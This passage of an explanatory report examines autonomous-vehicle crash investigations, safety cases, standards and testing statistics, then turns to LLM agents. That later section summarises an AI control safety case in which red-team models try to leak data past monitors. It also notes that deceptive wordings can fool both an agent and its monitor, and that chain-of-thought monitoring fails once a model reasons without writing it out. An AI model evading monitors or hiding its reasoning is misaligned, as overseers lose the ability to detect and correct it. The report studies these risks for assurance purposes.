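| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | None |
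| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software never predicted that she would walk across the road. It based its predictions on an object's goal and on its earlier positions, which show where it is heading. The software assigned the goal according to the object's label, so it normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the earlier positions and started again from a single one. The label "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds had lasted only 0.3 seconds when the software made its next forecast. A person walking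 at 1.4 metres per second moves about 40 centimetres in that time, which is little evidence of a crossing.

A steady label would have solved only part of the problem. The software assigned pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere it could predict a pedestrian's path from observed motion, but only while the label stayed "pedestrian", and it never gave her that label. The NTSB says the design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

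The last explicit rule covered emergencies, which the software defined as situations where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed its planned braking for one second so that it could recheck the hazard or the operator could take over. If braking within those limits could still avoid a collision after that second, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, because the design did not allow hard braking merely to soften an impact.

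At 45 mph (72 km/h), a car braking within those limits needs about 42 metres to stop. The woman was still about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software classified her as a bicycle that would continue along the next lane. If it had predicted her path correctly then, the car would have had just enough room for an ordinary stop, provided the brakes responded without delay. By 1.2 seconds before impact it was too late to stop, but braking immediately at 7 m/s², with the faster build-up that Uber later allowed, would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 23 mph.

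In its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB names the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, rather than any of these rules, as the probable cause. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The contributing factors include Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators.

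Uber's earlier crashes gave little warning. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and the test car was the striking vehicle in only two. But people inside the company knew the rules. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, which was incompatible with Uber's system. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risks it could anticipate from the software's limitations.

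Uber then changed the rules directly, so that the software kept an object's history when its label changed and no longer delayed emergency braking. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on. It reran the crash data through the new software and reported that the software identified the pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Because the new version also contained other changes, the rerun does not show which repair mattered. When road tests resumed, Uber kept them to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so they did not repeat the conditions of the crash.

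### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then set off again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) attributes the fault to one component, the Collision Detection Subsystem, which detected collisions and selected a response based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car was meant to stay where it was after some collisions and to pull over out of traffic after many others. The component classified this collision as a side impact, so it commanded the car to pull over.

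*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) traces the error further back. It draws on a law firm's report and a partly redacted technical analysis, published together in a document that Cruise commissioned. Koopman warns readers to assume that both show the company in the best possible light.

The Cruise car had started tracking the pedestrian 38 seconds before it hit her. At 4.8 seconds before impact, its forecasts for her and the other car were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for that possibility. It lost steady track of her at 2 seconds. She entered the Cruise car's lane at 0.78 seconds, when immediate braking would have avoided hitting her, but the software did not send its braking command until 0.25 seconds. By then it was reacting to "occupied space" in the lane and had stopped tracking her reliably as a person.

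The collision classifier depended on tracking data from just before the impact, so the gap in tracking made it misclassify the collision. The car's own body also blocked much of the lidar's view of the area close to the bumper. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after impact and began to pull away 0.05 seconds later. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. The car's second stop came early only because a front wheel had slipped against her body, which the software registered as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

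Cruise's notice therefore describes the last event in a longer sequence. Cruise said its repair, an update to the same subsystem, would have kept the car stationary in this crash. When Cruise filed the notice, it had installed the update only on its supervised test cars and had paused its driverless fleet, so it had not yet used the update in driverless service.

The fault would have been harder to find before the crash than after it, because Cruise's engineers would first have had to think of the scenario. Cruise staff described the demand to track a pedestrian through such an impact as an "insane hypothetical". After the crash, when the engineers knew what to search for, Cruise spent about three weeks searching its past driving and running simulations. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles.

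Koopman criticises the pull-over because the car moved off after hitting something it had not identified, without waiting for advice from its remote staff. A reviewer could have objected to that rule without predicting this particular crash, because the objection applies to any collision. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favoured quick pull-overs because its stranded cars had drawn heavy criticism for blocking traffic.

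### Waymo and school buses, 2025–2026

Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped for a school bus displaying its stop signals. From autumn 2025, Waymo robotaxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools another six.

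Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to an interaction between new and old software. The cars already had features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

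Waymo found this mechanism fairly quickly. Its monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, engineers identified the behaviour in October, and all affected cars had new software by 17 November. In December the company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles and said no collisions had resulted. Waymo trains the main parts of its system together, but its engineers could still describe the fault in terms of prediction and a named feature.

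Tests before release had not caught the problem. Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the failures were new in autumn 2025, Waymo's earlier safe miles were driven by different software and did not predict how the new version would behave around school buses.

The violations continued after the repair. Austin's school district reported five violations in November after an earlier update, according to Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the problem was fixed, and Waymo refused.

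The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus collecting children in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car's software then sent a human overseer, working remotely in Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The overseer replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

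The exchange was very easy to read, with a plain question and a one-word answer. The remote worker had the chance to correct the car but introduced the error instead. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the worker answered "No". The recall notice describes another way the same violation could happen, in which the car decided on its own to stop blocking traffic. Fixing that fault completely would not have prevented the worker's wrong answer.

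The NTSB has since added an incident on 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). The agency has not yet published a probable cause, and Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update.

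NHTSA kept the total number confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post about the filing. The post also quotes Waymo as saying that it has received no citations since March. A citation requires somebody to record the violation, so a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of violations would be. Koopman points out that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to see a car pass.

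Koopman also expects an end-to-end system to struggle with rare situations that have their own rules, such as a stop sign on a bus, which has a different meaning from one on a post. Koopman doesn't claim that an end-to-end architecture caused the violations, and Waymo's limited explanation points to a conflict between components.

### Tesla in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving relies on cameras and requires a driver to supervise. NHTSA began its investigation with four crashes that happened after a car entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). In March 2026 the agency issued two notices under the same title. The closing notice ends the preliminary stage and reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. The opening notice begins an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, which NHTSA must do before it can seek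 a recall (KSL, *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*).

The suspected defect is in what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, which should detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the software also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

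Tesla began developing an update to this system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA has concerns about both the original and updated systems, and it is examining six more recent incidents.

The public record doesn't support using this case to test how well investigators can diagnose an end-to-end car. In the fatal crash, in Arizona in late November 2023, a Model Y hit a stopped Toyota and a woman who had got out of it, according to KQED. That was before V12 replaced Tesla's rule-based driving code in 2024, so the end-to-end network almost certainly played no part. NHTSA's notices give no software version for the other eight. The six newer incidents probably involve end-to-end software, because NHTSA called them recent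 in March 2026, but their versions are not public either.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, asks for the missing versions. For each crash, Tesla must also state whether certain updates were installed, which visibility alerts the driver received, and how long before the crash the last alert came. NHTSA also wants vehicle logs, videos, and renderings of the planned path with the relevant road users. In Tesla's newer software, these renderings may come from the auxiliary outputs that Tesla says do not control the car, so they may not show what the plan depended on.

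The letter also shows how a regulator can examine a learned component that has no rule to read. For two versions of the system that judges visibility, NHTSA requests the size of the training data, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, the decision thresholds, and the counts of correct and false detections. It also requests ten randomly chosen training examples of each condition that triggers the system. NHTSA further asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert on the driver's display from red to yellow and removed the chime. Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026.

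### Diagnosis without prevention

Explicit parts helped investigators most in the Uber case. They could trace the failure from a changed label to a discarded history to a wrong forecast, and engineers could rewrite the rule that discarded the history. With an end-to-end network, investigators could still have replayed the sensor data, removed the bicycle or added a crosswalk, and watched whether the car braked, which would have shown what its behaviour depended on. But engineers would have had no single rule to rewrite, so they would have had to retrain the network and check what else had changed.

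An engineer could have done the same analysis before the crash, working out by hand what Uber's software would predict for someone walking a bicycle across the road between crosswalks. Explicit rules make such a case easy to check, but someone has to think of it first, which is the task of a risk assessment.

Each rule also looks reasonable on its own. Uber's delay guarded against false alarms, Cruise's pull-over cleared the road, and Waymo's feature kept buses moving. Each became dangerous when another part of the system supplied a wrong or unexpected input. A review of Waymo's priority-vehicle feature in July 2025 would not have found the later behaviour, because the predictions that triggered it did not yet exist. Engineers have to test the parts together to find such faults, and repeat the tests whenever one part changes.

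These cases cannot show how often explicit parts prevent crashes, because investigations begin with failures. If an engineer notices a bad forecast in a module's output and fixes the problem before release, there is no crash to report. Waymo's monitoring comes closest to a success. Engineers found a mechanism for the failure and changed the software before anyone was hurt, but only after the cars had begun to pass buses illegally on public roads.

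### Logs, disclosure and supervision

The four systems differ in company, year and sensors as well as architecture, and the investigations had different aims. The NTSB completed its Uber investigation and published a detailed timeline, while NHTSA's work on Tesla is unfinished and its notices are only a few pages long. The modular design of Uber's car is therefore not the only reason its crash is easier to explain than the Tesla crashes.

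Good logs account for part of the difference. The NTSB could reconstruct the sequence of labels because the car had recorded it and Uber handed it over. If the same modular car had kept only its speed and video, investigators would have had to guess the labels. An end-to-end car can also record its sensor data, planned path and warnings. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not identify crashes consistently because of limits in its data and labelling, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Modules in the driving software would not by themselves have fixed this weakness in record-keeping.

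People outside the company also need to receive the records. According to Koopman, more than 100 Cruise employees, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time the company was briefing regulators and the press. Cruise left it out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles maintains that Cruise did not disclose the dragging at their first meeting, and the department suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla's late crash reports. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

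Whether a software error hurt someone depended more on supervision. Uber's car had a human supervisor, but the tablet beside her showed a navigation screen and did not prompt her to do anything in the 19 minutes before the crash. The software tracked an object for more than five seconds before giving its first warning, 0.2 seconds before impact. The labels and forecasts that investigators later read line by line did not help her at the time. NHTSA has a similar concern about Tesla, that a driver who learns just before a crash that the cameras are failing can't do much about it.

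Cruise had removed the driver altogether. Koopman argues that a supervisor in the car could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact. The company's remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over.

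## Safety cases for modular, end-to-end and hybrid driving systems

Before a car carries anyone, its developer has to show that it is safe enough, usually with a safety case. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The claim states what the car will do and under which conditions. The evidence consists of test results, analyses and records, and the argument explains why that evidence supports the claim.

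### A safety case for one street

For the street outside the school, the developer of a modular car might claim that, in dry daylight and at no more than 20 km/h, the car will stop before touching a pedestrian who steps out at least 8 metres ahead. The developer would then divide this claim among the modules.

| Part of the car | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Reports the pedestrian within 0.3 seconds | Labelled test footage |
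| Prediction and planning | Order full braking within 0.2 seconds of the report | Tests on prepared lists of objects |
| Control and brakes | Stop the car within 3 metres of the order | Track tests |

At 20 km/h the car covers 5.6 metres per second, so it travels 2.8 metres in the half-second before the brakes act and another 3 metres while braking. It stops after 5.8 metres, with 2.2 metres to spare. An assessor can challenge each row separately, for example by asking whether the test footage included children in dark coats.

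However, all three rows can be true while the overall claim is false. Suppose the detector reports the child in time but keeps switching the label between "pedestrian" and "bicycle", and the planner waits for a steady label before it brakes. The detector passes its test, which measures only the delay before the first report. The planner also passes, because the prepared lists all had steady labels. But in the assembled car, the planner may never brake. Changing labels contributed to a similar failure in Uber's Tempe crash.

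Engineers can close this gap by requiring steady labels from the detector, but only once they notice that the planner depends on them. Proving each module safe would prove the whole car safe only if the other modules guaranteed every assumption it makes, and nobody can be sure of having listed them all. The safety case therefore also needs closed-loop tests of the whole car.

The claim also does not cover a child who steps out from behind a van 4 metres ahead. Every part would work as specified, and the car would still hit the child. At 10 km/h, it would stop in about 2.1 metres. No module test would reveal the need for a lower speed, because the fault is in the developer's specification for the car.

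### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, deals with malfunctions. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* divides these into random hardware faults and systematic software failures. Developers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. These ratings determine its Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (the lowest) to D.

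Engineers then turn each safety goal for the vehicle, such as braking for pedestrians, into requirements for individual components. Each requirement inherits the goal's level, and a higher level calls for stricter design and testing. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes the V-model that the standard uses for software. Engineers write increasingly detailed requirements down one side of the V and test the finished software against them up the other. The standard also lets developers split a level D requirement into two level B requirements on separate components if they can show that the components are sufficiently independent.

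Learned components fit this scheme poorly. Koopman and Wagner, in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, observe that a learned system's requirements are implicit in its training data, so there is no written list to test against. They also ask how anyone should rate controllability when nobody is driving. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite four more difficulties from Salay and colleagues. Training twice on the same data may produce different behaviour, the data may omit dangerous situations, the measured error rate may be unreliable, and engineers can't read the reasons for a decision. All four also apply to a learned pedestrian detector in a modular car. A modular design lets engineers compare the detector's output with the true scene, but it doesn't make the detector itself easier to read.

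ISO 21448 covers systems that are unsafe even when nothing has malfunctioned, a field called safety of the intended functionality. The causes include ambiguous sensor readings, foreseeable misuse and situations that no engineer has thought of. The child behind the van and Uber's failure to plan for people who cross away from a crosswalk both fall under this standard, because the software did what its designers intended. Developers have to search for such situations and reduce the risk from those they find.

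The editions below are those cited in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), with the UN rules added.

| Document | Edition | What it means for learned components |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | General software requirements and integrity levels |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | A search for situations the function can't handle |
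| UL 4600 | 2023 | A safety case for the whole product, learned parts included |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Requirements, data controls and a safety argument for AI components |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted June 2026 | A safety case for the whole driving system |

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is non-prescriptive. Developers choose their own methods but must argue that those methods are enough. ISO/PAS 8800, which deals most directly with AI, extends the two older ISO standards to how developers specify, train and test a learned component, including how they choose and manage its data. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard requires.

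The two UN instruments share their technical content but differ in legal force. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and EU members, and that these countries recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose whether to adopt into national law. Under both, the manufacturer must show that its system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver, and an authority or designated assessor reviews the safety case.

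UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the other duties. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible, monitor cars in service and install a recorder for safety-relevant data. The recorder could help investigators avoid some of the data gaps that hampered NHTSA's investigation of Tesla.

The rules do not require a particular architecture. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, found no numerical performance thresholds or required technology. One provision states only that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Much therefore depends on how assessors interpret the rules. The guidance document was still a draft in September 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026)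 lists March 2027 for its possible adoption. An earlier amendment, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers explain how they apply the human benchmark and would not presume any single approach to be better.

Sources disagree about when the rules take effect. UN News expected them to enter into force about a month after adoption. In September, a PwC consultant still expected Regulation No. 185 to enter into force in 2027, according to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on an industry summit.

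### Dividing the claim by situation

An end-to-end car has no modules to list in the rows of the table, but its developer can divide the claim by situation instead. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) does this for SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives in the CARLA simulator and accepts instructions in words.

Yu and colleagues list five functions of the whole system, such as reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection. They ask what would happen if a function failed in each situation, and set safety goals to prevent the serious outcomes. They also list what should happen when the car accepts a safe instruction, because a car that refused every instruction would be useless. They then divide each goal into smaller ones until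 evidence can support each one.

This gives an assessor something to examine without inspecting the network's internals. But a missing situation makes the safety argument incomplete, and the nine listed don't include a school bus with its stop arms out. The safety case also applies only to a car with a camera in the CARLA simulator, where other road users behave randomly.

One of the five functions is to comment on the driving scene. Yu and colleagues write that such explanations increase passengers' sense of safety. But a comment may not influence the steering, so an assessor should not count its accuracy as evidence about how the car drives.

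### How many miles are enough

A record of driving without serious harm is evidence of safety for any architecture. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how long that record must be, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark.

Suppose a self-driving fleet is exactly as dangerous as that, so λ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. If fatal crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that the fleet's rate is below the benchmark, a tester needs a distance so long that a fleet at the benchmark would have at most a 5% chance of completing it without a death:

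e^(−λn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. If one person died along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Even a fleet twice as safe as the benchmark has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

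Injuries are more frequent than deaths, so testing a car's injury rate takes fewer miles. At Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives about 3.9 million miles. But a low injury rate doesn't prove a low death rate, since a car could avoid most minor collisions and still fail at high speed.

Waymo has now driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, so a single company can collect this kind of evidence. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, gives reasons the total may still be misleading. Earlier experience could be invalidated by changes on the roads or by any software update, and updates may be weekly. The human death rate varies widely with conditions, and a company has an incentive to choose a rate that makes its cars look safer by comparison. A good average can also hide a concentrated risk, for example if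 a car rarely crashes but drives past stopped school buses.

Updates are a bigger problem for a network trained as a whole because it has no separate modules whose test results could stay valid after a change. Koopman told Yoshida that a Waymo robotaxi rebuilt around end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle".

Aerospace engineers already knew the limits of such testing. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that Kalra and Paddock cite neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, who had worked on the problem almost 25 years earlier.

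### Simulation as evidence

Simulation can produce test miles faster than any fleet can drive them, and it can repeat a rare event thousands of times. Waymo uses an automated critic to look for bad driving in millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles. Wayve, a London company that builds end-to-end driving models, has trained generative models called GAIA to produce artificial driving video, so its engineers can create hazardous scenes without staging them on a road.

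But simulated miles are evidence only about dangers that the simulator reproduces. If simulated fog hides less than real fog, another billion miles will repeat the error. The draft UN rules therefore have authorities judge whether a manufacturer's simulation is credible, and let them demand further tests. A simulator learned from a company's own recordings needs particular care. If those recordings contain no school buses with their stop arms out, the simulator and the driving model may both get such a scene wrong, and the test will not reveal the error.

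### Checkers and the failures they share

A developer who can't show that a planner is safe can try to show that a monitor will stop its dangerous plans. Koopman and Wagner suggested building such monitors from conventional software developed to a high integrity level. The safety case could then depend mostly on a small, readable component while the planner remained opaque.

Waymo's cars carry a validation layer that checks every trajectory the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls the layer independent, but it is also AI-based, drawing on reinforcement learning and generative AI. An engineer can code a limit on braking force in one line, but the layer has to detect a pedestrian before it can predict a collision with one, so it needs its own safety evidence.

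Nvidia instead pairs two planners. According to Nikkei Business, a classical stack and a learned "reasoning" stack each produce a trajectory, and an arbitration layer compares them in real time and selects one. The car then has a second plan when the first looks dangerous, but this helps only if at least one plan is safe and the arbitration layer selects a safe one, so the safety case has to cover that layer too. Nvidia also compresses its 34-billion-parameter model to about 2 billion parameters for use in cars, and tests of the large model are not enough to show how the small one drives.

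The value of a checker depends heavily on its independence. Suppose the planner proposes one dangerous plan per million miles and the checker catches 99% of them. If the checker's misses have nothing to do with what misled the planner, one dangerous plan gets through per 100 million miles. Now suppose that 10% of the planner's failures deceive the checker as well, perhaps because both rely on a camera blinded by the sun. With p for the planner's failure rate, s for the shared fraction and m for the checker's miss rate on the rest, the rate of dangerous plans that get through is

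p × [s + (1 − s) × m] = 10⁻⁶ × [0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01] = 1.09 × 10⁻⁷ per mile.

That is about 10.9 per 100 million miles, almost eleven times the original estimate. Even if the checker caught 99.9% of the other failures, about 10.1 dangerous plans would still get through. Cutting the shared fraction from 10% to 1% would reduce the figure to about 2, so adding a second kind of sensor may help more than improving a checker that uses the same camera.

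A developer could easily overlook this. If engineers test the checker on faults they inserted themselves, they may measure a catch rate of 99%. The rate on the planner's real failures would be 89.1%, but at one failure per million miles, engineers would need 100 million miles of driving to collect even a hundred of them.

Checkers also reject some safe plans. If this one does so once every 10,000 miles, the car will brake or swerve unnecessarily about 100 times for each dangerous plan the checker stops. That gives developers a reason to relax the limits. Uber delayed emergency braking by a second because it was worried about false alarms.

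### Whether an end-to-end car can be assured

The case for assuring end-to-end systems starts from the public's need for cars that behave safely. Module tests alone never showed that a car would do so, and the UN rules accept evidence about the whole system. A developer can divide the safety claim by driving situation, support it with evidence from driving and simulation, and add a checker. Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that joint training has its own safety advantages and that explanations of the network's decisions can contribute to safety analysis. Peter Schaefer, a senior executive at the chipmaker Infineon, told Yoshida that end-to-end AI will make driverless cars possible, but that "we cannot trust the outcome" blindly.

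Critics doubt that behavioural tests cover enough situations. Mauricio Muñoz expects end-to-end systems to malfunction more often because a large network can learn more shortcuts than a module with a narrow task. For example, a network might learn to slow down outside a school by copying the car ahead. It would pass every test in which the car ahead slowed down, but could fail on an empty road. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Yoshida that these systems work well near normal conditions but could fail badly when a scene no longer matches what they have seen. She also thinks companies test too little.

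Adding a checker doesn't fully resolve these critics' objections. In Agarwal's comparison for General Motors, guardrails make an end-to-end model safer but leave it hard to inspect and validate. The comparison isn't neutral, because GM is promoting its own hybrid, but it is consistent with the shared-failure calculation, in which the planner's failure rate still matters even with an excellent checker.

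Koopman's broader objection also applies to modular cars. Automotive standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which Koopman says amounts to a car not being dangerous enough to be recalled. He compares it to food that is merely non-toxic, when people want it to be edible. A manufacturer could meet the definition without specifying who handles a car that goes outside its intended conditions.

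These objections don't rule out a safety case for an end-to-end car, but that case would rely on fewer independent sources of evidence. If the developer of a modular car has too few miles, tests of the detector and planner still give an assessor some confidence. With an end-to-end car, the assessor must rely more on the mileage, the simulator and the checker, each of which can miss the same situations as the driving model. This may be why developers mostly combine learned driving with rule-based safety limits, a practice the PwC consultant described in September 2026.

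### Safety cases for LLM agents

Researchers have begun to adapt safety cases to LLM agents. Korbak, Clymer and colleagues published an early example in *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), about a hypothetical agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak sensitive data. Their argument relies on testing the controls around the agent rather than proving that the agent means well. A red team builds models that try to steal data in a copy of the working environment, and the developers measure how often monitoring and other controls stop them. The argument also depends on three claims: that the red team's models are as effective at stealing data as the real agent could be, that the controls work at least as well in real use, and that the developers extrapolate cautiously from the test.

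In this approach, the explicit structure is outside the model. An agent can affect the world only through its tools, so developers can restrict, record and inspect every call. For some claims, this gives stronger evidence than a car developer can get. For example, developers can prove the refund check's conditional guarantee about unlisted cards just by reading its code, without needing the equivalent of 275 million miles of driving.

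No comparable proof exists for the claim that the agent treats each customer fairly, because no code defines fairness. Developers can use statistics instead. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, about 30,000 refunds without a violation would show, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below one in 10,000. But the result holds only for customers like those in the test, and a change to the model, its instructions or its tools may invalidate it, just as an update may invalidate the evidence from a car's earlier miles.

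Shared failures are also a greater danger for agents than for cars. If a second language model monitors the first, the two may have learned from similar text and misread the same message. A dishonest customer can also try different wordings until one deceives both models and then use it repeatedly, whereas a driving hazard such as fog isn't chosen to exploit a car's weaknesses. A shared fraction measured at 10% in ordinary use could then rise towards 100%.

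Julian Schulz's *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes using an agent's written reasoning as evidence in a safety case. The developer would first show that this reasoning is a binding structure for dangerous tasks, meaning the model can't carry them out without writing it, and then that a monitor would detect the danger in the text. The first step fails once a model can do such a task without writing out its reasoning, so developers would have to repeat the test for every new model.

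## Experiments that change the stated reasoning and watch the behaviour

An agent's written reasoning can support a safety case only if it affects what the agent does. For a self-driving car, researchers test this by changing the text, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the car behaves differently. Reading the text isn't enough, because the car may produce both the text and its trajectory from the camera images, without the text affecting the trajectory.

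### Measuring the effect of an edit

Manalu and colleagues ran this test on four vision-language-action models in October 2026. For each scene, a model receives camera images, a record of the car's recent motion and some text, such as a driving instruction. It writes its reasoning and then produces a trajectory, a list of points (waypoints) that the car should reach at fixed times. This trajectory is the baseline, a_self. The researchers then replace the reasoning with an edited version, keep the other inputs and the random seed the same, and let the model produce a new trajectory, a_T, where T is the kind of edit.

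They measure the gap between the two trajectories mainly by average displacement error (ADE), the average distance between matching waypoints. If each trajectory has H waypoints, written w₁ to w_H and w′₁ to w′_H, then

ADE(a, a′) = (1/H) · Σ ‖wᵢ − w′ᵢ‖.

Engineers normally use ADE to compare a planned path with a human driver's. Here both paths come from the same model, so a large value means the edit changed the plan, whether for better or worse.

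A model may also react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. Manalu and colleagues therefore subtract the effect of a harmless paraphrase in the same scene s:

Δ_T(s) = ADE(a_T(s), a_self(s)) − ADE(a_paraphrase(s), a_self(s)).

Suppose that outside the school a model writes, "Slow down for the pedestrian at the kerb." Paraphrasing this sentence moves the model's waypoints by 0.2 metres on average, while replacing it with a claim that the path is clear moves them by 1.2 metres. The change of meaning therefore accounts for 1 metre. For comparison, the researchers also blank the camera images and measure how far the waypoints move. If they move by 4 metres, changing the meaning has 25% of the effect of blanking the images.

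### Five edits to four driving models

Two of the five edits remove the content, one by deleting the text and the other by replacing it with an equally long string of full stops. The remaining three change the decision. In a swap, the model receives a decision sentence from another scene. In a rewrite, a language model alters the decision, for example from nudging left around a truck to nudging right. In a negation, a fixed template reverses the decision, so that "stop to yield to the pedestrian" becomes a statement that the path is clear and there is no need to stop.

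The designs differ in how the text can affect the trajectory. AutoVLA generates its waypoints as a continuation of its reasoning, so they directly follow the edited words. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, both from Nvidia, write a single sentence, and a separate network then generates the trajectory from the language model's internal state. ORION's planner receives an internal vector instead of the words. The researchers excluded a fifth model, OmniDrive, because its planner does not receive the reasoning. No experiment is needed to show that OmniDrive's text is a descriptive structure, since it was designed that way.

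The table gives the average effect of each edit in metres, after subtracting the effect of the paraphrase. DriveLM has 799 scenes, and PhysicalAI-AV has 349 recorded driving events.

| Model and test set | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
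| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
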